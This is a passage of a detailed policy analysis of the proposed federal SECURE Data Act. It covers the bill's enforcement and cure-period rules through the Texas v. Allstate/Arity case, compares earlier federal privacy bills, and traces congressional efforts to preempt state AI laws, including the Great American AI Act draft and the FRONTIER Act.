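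Guthrie's argument that the United States is "competing with China to innovate" is harder to connect with these rules. Most of them apply to the lenders, landlords and employers that use AI systems, and requiring a landlord to explain an AI-based rejection to a renter does little to slow the companies that build the most advanced models. Some rules, such as Colorado's documentation requirement, apply to developers and could burden small ones. The cost estimate that Crenshaw cites for California's new regulations does not show how large the burden from AI rules alone would be, because it also includes cybersecurity audits.

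The innovation argument is weakest when used to defend the human-review test, because Congress could add California's three conditions for a reviewer to section 3(j) without restricting how anyone develops or trains a model. Companies that already review decisions properly would need to change little.

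## Texas v. Allstate and the bill's enforcement rules

On January 13, 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data business, Arity, over the sale of drivers' location data. It was the first lawsuit by a state attorney general under a comprehensive privacy law, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). EPIC cites the case in arguing against section 12 of the SECURE Data Act, which sets out how the FTC and the states would enforce the bill.

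### What Texas alleges

Arity makes tracking software that other companies build into their phone apps. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the suit, *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate for Unlawful Data Collection*, the software recorded a phone's location, motion-sensor readings, and the start and end of each trip. Arity also inferred events such as speeding and distracted driving. A person who let an app use her location to find cheap gas would also unknowingly turn on Arity's data collection. The software's data did not identify her by name, but Texas says the app publishers also licensed the personal data they held.

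Attorney General Ken Paxton said the companies paid apps "millions of dollars" to install the software, according to Insurance Business' *Texas attorney general sues Allstate and Arity*. His office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Allstate and Arity* (2025), puts the number of people affected at more than 45 million nationwide. Texas alleges that insurers used the data to raise premiums or drop drivers. Allstate replied that Arity helps people get an accurate price "after they consent in a simple and transparent way", according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). The complaint also alleges that carmakers such as Toyota, Mazda and Jeep sold drivers' data, but Texas did not sue them, according to The Record.

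According to EFF, Texas is suing under its privacy act, its data broker law and a state insurance law against unfair and deceptive practices. Texas says the companies violated the privacy act by selling sensitive data without consent, giving inadequate notice and offering no proper opt-out. Law360's *Texas Is Entering New Privacy Enforcement Era* reports that the state also objects to a privacy policy that denied selling personal information for money.

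Much of the litigation so far has been about which companies Texas can sue in its own courts. In April 2025, Judge Vince Santini dismissed the parent company, Allstate Corp., and one Arity company, Arity 875. Neither is incorporated or headquartered in Texas, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025). His order was one page long, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Three Allstate insurers and two other Arity companies were still defendants in December, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' court filing *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025).

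Texas appealed over Arity 875, and the case was 16 months old when the court heard argument on May 21, 2026. *Texas Panel Weighs If AG Can Sue Allstate Data Unit In State* (Martínez, 2026) reported that the judges pressed the lawyers on the company's ties to Texas users' data. The judges seemed split, but the chief justice scoffed at the company's argument that Paxton had to sue in Illinois, according to *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

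### Texas's own cure period

Fitzgerald told Congress that the bill would let a company like Allstate avoid any penalty by fixing the violation within 45 days, "even though the damage is already done". She is right about the bill, but the Texas law has the same weakness. It gives every company 30 days to fix a violation, and this provision has no expiration date, according to White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era in Data Privacy*.

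Texas followed this procedure. It sent Arity a notice in November 2024 identifying the provisions it thought Arity was breaking, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. Texas says Arity did not cure the violations in time, so the state could include them in its suit. The bill's longer cure period of 45 days would have made almost no difference, because it would have ended by January 13 if Texas sent the notice by November 29. The case shows that an enforcer can sue despite a mandatory cure period, at least when the company does not fix the alleged violations.

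Two details still favor EPIC. First, the Texas statute requires more proof of a cure. A company must send the attorney general documents showing how it fixed the problem, notify affected consumers whose contact details it has, and change its internal policies where necessary. Under the bill, it would only have to state in writing that it had cured the violation and would not repeat it. Second, Texas could have fallen back on its insurance and data broker claims if Arity had cured the privacy violations, and the bill would probably override at least the data broker law.

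The objection is stronger outside Texas. In Connecticut, for example, the mandatory cure period ended in December 2024, and the attorney general now decides whether to offer one. The bill would bring back the mandatory period.

### Who could sue whom under the bill

Section 12 of the U.S. House bill lets a state attorney general, but no other state agency, sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. Texas would have to send the FTC a copy of its complaint, before filing if feasible, and the FTC could join the case. If the FTC or the Justice Department sued Arity first, Texas could not sue it over the same violations until that case ended.

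Arity could object to jurisdiction again if Texas sued in a Texas federal court. COPPA lets a state serve a company with a lawsuit wherever the company can be found, but section 12 has no such clause. Texas could avoid the dispute by suing in Illinois under the same federal law.

The bill would probably not cover the three Allstate insurers, because its exemption for financial institutions includes insurers. Texas's privacy law has a similar exemption, which may be why the notice went to Arity. Arity could try another exemption, for data that a company handles in activities under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It would argue that a driving record sold to an insurer for pricing is a kind of consumer report. The sale would then fall under that older and in some ways stricter law, but the argument would not easily cover data that Arity sold for other purposes.

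Texas might keep its insurance claims. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal law does not override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The SECURE Data Act mentions insurance only in passing. Texas would have a good argument for keeping claims about how insurers set prices, and a weaker one for claims about a data company's sales.

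### What counts as a cure

Suppose Arity has sold a Houston driver's trip data to four insurers without her consent, and Texas sends Arity a notice under the bill on March 1. By April 15, Arity has added a proper consent screen, stopped selling the trip data of anyone who declines, and sent Texas the required statement, but the four insurers still have the driver's data.

The bill does not define "cure". Arity would argue that it has cured the violation because it now obeys the law. Texas would answer that nothing has been cured for this driver, and that a sale cannot be cured unless Arity can get the data back. Arity has the better textual argument, because most violations are complete by the time an enforcer hears of them, and companies could seldom use the right to cure on Texas's reading. If Arity won, the sale would not count as a violation, because under the bill a cure means "there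 shall be no violation".

Congress could prevent this result by adding one sentence to the bill. Under California's privacy statute, for instance, improving security after a data breach does not cure the breach. A similar rule for sensitive data that a company has already sold would keep the cure period for bad privacy notices and late replies, which a company can correct.

The state attorneys general argue that a permanent cure period encourages companies to wait to comply until an enforcer contacts them. The bill does create that incentive, because a company that cures a violation in time pays nothing for what it did before. If the company continues the same violation after its cure, an enforcer can sue. A different violation seems to require a new notice and another 45-day cure period.

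One argument for the cure period is that drivers are protected sooner if a company stops selling location data within 45 days than if a lawsuit spends more than a year on jurisdiction. This is a good reason to let enforcers offer a cure, but a weaker reason to require one for every violation, even deliberate ones, because enforcers who expect a quick fix can offer time without being required to.

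### Civil penalties

The state officials wrote that the bill provides no civil penalties in state actions, and section 12 supports their reading. It lets a state seek an order to stop the violation, an order to comply, "damages, restitution, or other compensation" for residents, and other appropriate "legal and equitable relief". Texas could argue that the last phrase includes civil penalties, which the Supreme Court called a legal remedy in *Tull v. United States* (1987). A court would probably reject that argument because the phrase sets no amount and section 12 refers to the FTC Act's penalties only in its rules for the FTC.

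The officials also say that the bill differs in this respect from similar federal laws, citing the medical and banking rules. But COPPA, which they present as a model in the same letter, does not mention civil penalties in its clause on state suits either.

| | Texas privacy law | Bill, if Texas sues | Bill, if the FTC sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cure | 30 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $7,500 | None named | Up to $53,088, at the 2025 rate |
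| Compensation for drivers | None named | Damages and restitution | Refunds and damages |
| Order to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bill improves on the Texas privacy law in one way, by letting Texas win money for the drivers themselves, but damages require proof of loss. If Arity sold trip data on 100,000 Texans, and 2,000 of them could show that their premiums rose by $300, damages would come to $600,000. Under the current Texas law, a penalty of only $50 per driver would come to $5 million, and no driver would have to prove anything. A federal court might make Arity give up its profits or destroy the data, but those orders would be at the judge's discretion.

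The bill would give the FTC much stronger powers than it has now, because a violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, as a COPPA violation does. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, paid a $275 million civil penalty in a COPPA case in 2022. To get a penalty, the FTC must show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. It must also first offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it.

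The FTC's case against General Motors shows how the bill's cure period could prevent fines that the bill would otherwise allow. In January 2025 the agency accused the carmaker of selling drivers' location and behavior data without proper consent. The settlement barred GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. GM paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless it breaks a specific rule. The bill would create such a rule, but GM had ended the program in 2024, before the FTC acted, so it could probably have avoided a fine by answering a notice with a letter. GM did have to pay in its May settlement with California, where public enforcers do not have to offer a cure period.

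### Private lawsuits

If Arity ignored the Houston driver's request to opt out, she could complain to the FTC or to Texas but could not sue under the bill. Fitzgerald objects that government enforcers usually pursue systemic problems rather than individual complaints. The Texas privacy law does not let individuals sue either.

Federal privacy statutes differ on this point. Individuals cannot sue under COPPA or HIPAA, but they can under four laws that Fitzgerald cites, all of which set fixed sums for at least some violations:

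- the Video Privacy Protection Act, at least $2,500;
- the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which covers state motor vehicle records, also at least $2,500;
- the Cable Communications Policy Act, $100 a day or $1,000, whichever is higher;
- the Fair Credit Reporting Act, $100 to $1,000 for willful violations.

Fixed sums make a suit worthwhile when a person cannot measure her loss in money. They are also why companies fear class actions, since the 45 million people in the Arity database could claim $112.5 billion at $2,500 each.

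The bipartisan bills of 2022 and 2024 were meant to avoid both problems. They would have let people seek court orders and actual damages but generally not fixed sums. Under the 2022 bill, a person could not have sued small companies, and before suing a larger one she would have had to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general and give them 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. The Houston driver could have recovered a $300 premium increase and her lawyer's fees, but a driver whose premium stayed the same would have had little to gain except a court order to stop the practice.

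Illinois offers the most evidence on private suits. Its biometric law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since 2019 the state's supreme court has let people sue without showing any other injury. In 2023 the same court held that each unlawful fingerprint scan is a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, whose workers had scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs, estimated that it could owe $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people, a sum far out of proportion to the harm. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, which would bring the total for 9,500 workers down to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

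Private plaintiffs also sued over a violation that public enforcers had not pursued. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 for scanning faces in their photographs, and the company paid $650 million. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Texas did not sue over the same feature until 2022. Its $1.4 billion settlement was larger, but the money went to the state.

Bridegan, the former Texas enforcer, cited that settlement to Congress in June as one of his examples in support of public enforcement. It is good evidence that a determined attorney general can enforce a privacy law without private suits. But the Texas biometric law allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and has no cure period, so his example depends on two advantages that the SECURE Data Act would deny to states.

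Supporters' other argument, that private suits enrich lawyers over technical mistakes, applies mainly to suits for fixed damages. Federal courts already exclude some of these claims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit bureau whose files wrongly linked them to terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the false alerts only to the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. By the same reasoning, if Congress allowed private suits, a driver whose trip data Arity had sold could probably sue in federal court, while one whose data it had only stored might fail. A right to sue like the one in the 2022 bill would therefore carry much less risk of another White Castle case.

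### The FTC's capacity

Without private suits, the FTC would have to do more of the enforcement. In 2019 the agency told Congress that it had about 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security, and that Britain's privacy regulator had about 500. In May 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was reducing the whole agency, which also handles antitrust and consumer fraud, from about 1,300 employees to about 1,100. That is close to its size in 2019, so the 2019 count is probably still a fair estimate of its privacy staff.

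Under the bill, those employees would also have to run the data broker registry, enforce the rules against telephone companies and handle complaints from people after companies denied their appeals. In each case, they would have to send a written notice and check whether the company had actually cured the violation. The bill has no section on money or staff for this work, although data brokers would pay the agency a registration fee.

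## Earlier federal bills, the AI preemption draft and the bill's prospects

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers. Pallone, who then chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated the American Data Privacy and Protection Act with its senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Republicans got a national standard that would override most state privacy laws, and in return Democrats got strict limits on data, a civil rights rule and a right for individuals to sue.

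The committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, but opposition from Democratic leaders outside the committee kept it from a House vote. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, mistakenly writes that the bill "failed to advance out of committee".

### Why the 2022 bill failed

The 2022 bill's main data rule, which Maryland later borrowed, would have let a company collect, use or share personal data only as far as necessary for a product the person had requested, or for one of 17 listed purposes such as security. One of those purposes was internal research, but only to improve the product for which the company had collected the data. A soccer app could have studied parents' messages to fix its calendar, but would have struggled to justify training a general chatbot on them. The SECURE Data Act's exception for internal research has no such limit.

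The 2022 bill would also have let people nationwide use a single FTC page to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and it would have required companies to honor a universal opt-out. Californians now have state versions of both tools.

Its exceptions to preemption preserved the Illinois biometric law and Californians' right to sue after certain data breaches. CalPrivacy could have enforced the federal law in California.

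These concessions did not satisfy California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, who cast the committee's two votes against the bill. Eshoo had proposed making it a minimum standard that states could exceed, but the committee rejected her amendment. On September 1, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's laws, and she never scheduled a vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected to what she saw as loopholes in the bill's enforcement.

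Pelosi's objection was weak as a comparison of the two texts, because California's privacy law had no equivalent of the bill's civil rights rule and let individuals sue only over data breaches. She had a better argument about how the laws could change. A ballot initiative that California's voters approved in 2020 lets the state legislature amend the privacy law only in ways that further its purpose. Congress could have weakened the federal law by an ordinary vote, and preemption would have kept California from restoring the lost protections.

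### Why the 2024 bill failed

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Cantwell's support removed the main obstacle in the Senate. The draft kept most of the 2022 bill's limits on data and its civil rights rule but dropped a two-year delay before individuals could sue.

Quinlan describes its preemption as "very broad" and says it would have displaced the Illinois biometric law. It would have displaced that law's rules but not its penalties. A gym member in Chicago whose fingerprint a company misused could still have sued under the federal law and claimed the fixed sums set by the Illinois one.

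A House subcommittee approved the draft by voice vote in May. In June, McMorris Rodgers removed the civil rights rule and the required assessments of algorithms to win Republican support. Civil rights groups then opposed the bill, and the change did not win over the House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who disliked the right to sue. On June 27, McMorris Rodgers canceled the full committee's vote minutes before the meeting. As Whittaker notes, this bill never left committee.

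The SECURE Data Act does not provide for private lawsuits, which Republican leaders rejected in 2024. It also omits most of the concessions Democrats received in 2022 for accepting preemption. The table compares the three privacy bills with a draft AI law that two House members released the day after the June hearing.

| | SECURE Data Act | 2022 privacy bill | 2024 privacy bill | June 2026 AI draft |
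|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any that "relates to" its provisions | Those "covered by" its provisions, with a list of exceptions | Those "covered by" its provisions, with a different list | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models |
| How long | No end date | No end date | No end date | Three years |
| Limits on personal data | What the disclosed purposes require | What the requested product or a listed purpose requires | Much the same as in 2022 | None |
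| Civil rights | Existing federal law only | New ban on discriminatory uses of data | The same ban, until June 2024 | None |
| Private suits over privacy | None | Court orders and actual damages, after a two-year delay | The same without the delay, plus fixed sums for some claims | None |

### Attempts to block state AI laws

Republicans had already tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

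Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike the ban. In a statement quoted in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, she argued that Congress could not block the states until it had passed a children's online safety law and "an online privacy framework". Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the ban. The Cato paper attributes that vote to Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, but Cruz voted with the majority. Blackburn's argument gives Republicans who want to preempt state AI laws a reason to pass a privacy law first, though a weak law might not satisfy her.

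In November 2025, Scalise said that House leaders wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill. President Trump supported the idea, but Congress left the ban out. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal AI standard that would override conflicting state laws. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the June draft as a response to that order.

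### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Trahan, both members of the Energy and Commerce Committee, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. Obernolte had helped write the SECURE Data Act, while Trahan had warned at the hearing about what AI models could infer from brokers' data. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two other Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, joined them. The sponsors wanted public comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

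The 269-page draft includes sections on AI education, layoffs, cybersecurity and research. Its main safety rules cover "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before.

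Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have heavier duties. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

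In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). Samp, Tobey and colleagues explain in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that "development" means what a developer does or directs before a model is deployed. States could still enforce laws on how companies use AI, as well as generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud.

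This clause is much narrower than section 15 of the SECURE Data Act. It names the activity that states may not regulate, and the word "specifically" means it doesn't block laws that affect AI only incidentally. It also expires after three years unless Congress renews it, whereas section 15 would limit states until Congress passed another law to restore their powers.

But the AI draft's preemption covers any AI model, while its main safety duties cover only frontier developers. For example, Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. A small company with an image generator could then stop publishing its summary without becoming subject to the draft's main safety duties. The SECURE Data Act has a similar defect.

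The draft would also displace the frontier safety laws of California and New York, and a similar Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature. Trahan's office said these laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing the laws and preempting them. The term has some basis, because Samp and colleagues found that the federal rules borrow heavily from all three. However, the federal rules on risk plans and audits would expire after three years.

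### Who opposed the draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws. Carson said the draft would make federal law a ceiling on state AI legislation rather than a floor, which is also the main objection to the privacy bill.

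The objection is weaker against a ban that lasts at most three years, but three years is a long time in AI. If a new danger emerged in how companies train models, a state could not respond until the ban expired, and by then those models could be in wide use. The draft's safety rules would offer some protection in the meantime, though mostly against catastrophes.

The draft also had critics who wanted less regulation. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but objected to "aggressive" audits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

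### What the two bills would do together

If a ten-person company in Denver trains a model on old rental applications and sells it to landlords, Colorado's new AI law requires the company to tell them about the model's limitations and training data. Landlords who use the model to reject applicants must explain the refusals and offer human review.

The AI draft would not affect the landlords' duties, because they concern the use of a model. The SECURE Data Act would probably override them. The company's duty to inform landlords is more likely to survive that act, but the company could challenge it under the AI draft by arguing that a rule about training data regulates development.

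Colorado could answer that its rule concerns what a company tells its customers, not how it builds a model. That is a good argument, but the draft would make the dispute harder to settle because it defines "deploy" only as making a *frontier* model available to others. The company could claim that it never deploys its small model and that everything it does counts as development. A court would probably prefer the ordinary meaning of "deploy". Congress could avoid the question by deleting "frontier" from the definition.

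If the company won, a rejected renter's only remaining protection would be the privacy bill's opt-out, and she would lose that if an employee clicked to approve the refusal. She would gain nothing from the AI draft in return, because a ten-person company with a small model is not a frontier developer.

The two preemption clauses would have overlapped only briefly. If both bills had become law on January 1, 2027, and the AI clause had taken effect at once, the privacy clause would have started in 2029 and the AI clause would have expired at the start of 2030. Colorado could have enforced its rules for developers again once the AI clause expired, but not its rules for landlords.

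### The FRONTIER Act

The six sponsors never introduced the whole June draft. On July 23 they introduced its part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill keeps the draft's audits and safety incident reports, and its requirements vary with the developer's size. Franklin said coverage now depends on how much a developer spends on AI research and development.

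The new bill also seems to aim for narrower preemption. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say it sets a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". That standard would not cover many state rules on AI development, including those on training data. Peters credited the changes to comments from researchers and civil society groups. Carson's group, ARI, agreed that the bill was better but still wanted major changes, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

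LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees and that neither had acted on it by September 9. Even so, the bill had moved further toward a compromise than the SECURE Data Act, because Democrats helped write it and its sponsors revised it after criticism.

### The SECURE Data Act after the hearing

The privacy bill has gained two cosponsors, Florida Republicans Neal Dunn and Laurel Lee, and now has 11 sponsors, none of them Democrats. At the end of August, LegiScan listed no committee vote, no amended text and no Senate companion. In late September, Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". He cited the few remaining working days, competing priorities such as catastrophic AI risk, and the lack of any bipartisan privacy bill with real momentum.

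The committee has made more progress on children's data. Guthrie and Pallone agreed on a revised Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), which the House passed in June. It would require online platforms to have reasonable policies to protect minors from harms such as sexual abuse. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported that the revised bill would also protect older teenagers' privacy, create a federal list of data brokers and override fewer state laws than the original. The Senate had not taken it up by September.

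The KIDS Act shows that the two men can agree on some of the same subjects when the preemption clause is narrower. It would also create a broker registry, one of the few parts of the SECURE Data Act that most state laws lack. If the registry passed separately, supporters of the larger bill would have one less reason to offer Democrats for accepting it.

Republicans soon strained that agreement. On September 1 the subcommittee that had held the June hearing approved Houchin's GUARDIAN Act over Democratic opposition. The act would require social media platforms to get a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone under 16. Pallone said it "directly contradicts" the KIDS Act and could expose teenagers' private conversations to hostile parents.

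The GUARDIAN Act has the same age limit as the SECURE Data Act but differs in three ways that the latter's opponents might welcome. It would preempt only state laws that conflict with it, give companies five days to fix a violation instead of 45, and let parents withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Republicans on the subcommittee have therefore already accepted rules for children that the SECURE Data Act lacks.

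### The states in 2026

States kept passing privacy laws while the federal bill was pending. Oklahoma's law, enacted in late March, was the first new comprehensive privacy law in nearly two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Recent Lull in State Privacy Laws, Explained* (2026). Three more states followed, and Quinlan singles out Vermont's law as more expansive.

Several states also strengthened their existing laws. Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware passed amendments on subjects including precise location, facial recognition, children's data and inferences about sensitive matters. Delaware will require companies to investigate third parties before sharing personal data with them, and to keep records of those checks. The SECURE Data Act has no similar requirement. New Jersey is expanding its rules on data brokers, and Texas, Utah, Louisiana and California are adopting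 rules that require apps to take account of users' ages.

Jones, speaking for the technology companies' trade group, describes these changes as a growing patchwork that raises costs, and calls for a national framework. Zweifel-Keegan is less sure that the laws are diverging. He points out that Connecticut's overhaul largely borrowed from other states, which can make it easier for a company to follow several laws at once. He expects new regulations, such as California's, to affect companies more than the amendments do. The number of state laws is therefore a poor measure of the burden on business.

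Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022, 15 had them when Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released their draft in April 2024, and 23 have them now. As more states pass these laws, more companies have a reason to want federal preemption, but more members of Congress also have a law in their own state to defend.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The SECURE Data Act will lapse that day unless both chambers pass it first. Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so the 2022 bill lapsed in January 2023 despite its 53 votes. The FRONTIER, GUARDIAN and KIDS Acts face the same deadline.

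Republicans could still try to attach the privacy bill to major legislation in December, as Scalise tried with AI preemption a year earlier. That attempt failed even with the president's support. The privacy bill has not had a committee vote, and it would need Democratic support in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes.

Joyce can reintroduce the bill in January, but Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again. His condition for preemption is a federal law stronger than any state's, and the SECURE Data Act falls far short of that. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. They are much more likely to start from the text of the 2022 or 2024 bill than from Joyce's.

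Their party's victory does not remove the obstacles that stopped those bills. Democrats also controlled both chambers in 2022, but their leaders blocked the bill. California's Democrats now have more to protect, including the deletion platform and the new rules on automated decisions. A bill that satisfied them would also need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and Republicans still object to private lawsuits.

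Businesses could push Republicans toward a deal, since they can no longer expect Congress to pass a weak national standard and will have to comply with more state laws each year. Soto suggested one possible trade at the June hearing, stronger preemption in exchange for court orders and lawyers' fees. It would avoid the large fixed damages that companies fear, but it falls well short of what Pallone has asked for.

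Congress is more likely to agree on smaller measures, such as a data broker registry or protections for teenagers, because Guthrie and Pallone have already negotiated both. These measures would leave most state privacy laws in force, but they would do little for an adult in Ohio who wants a retailer to delete her data.
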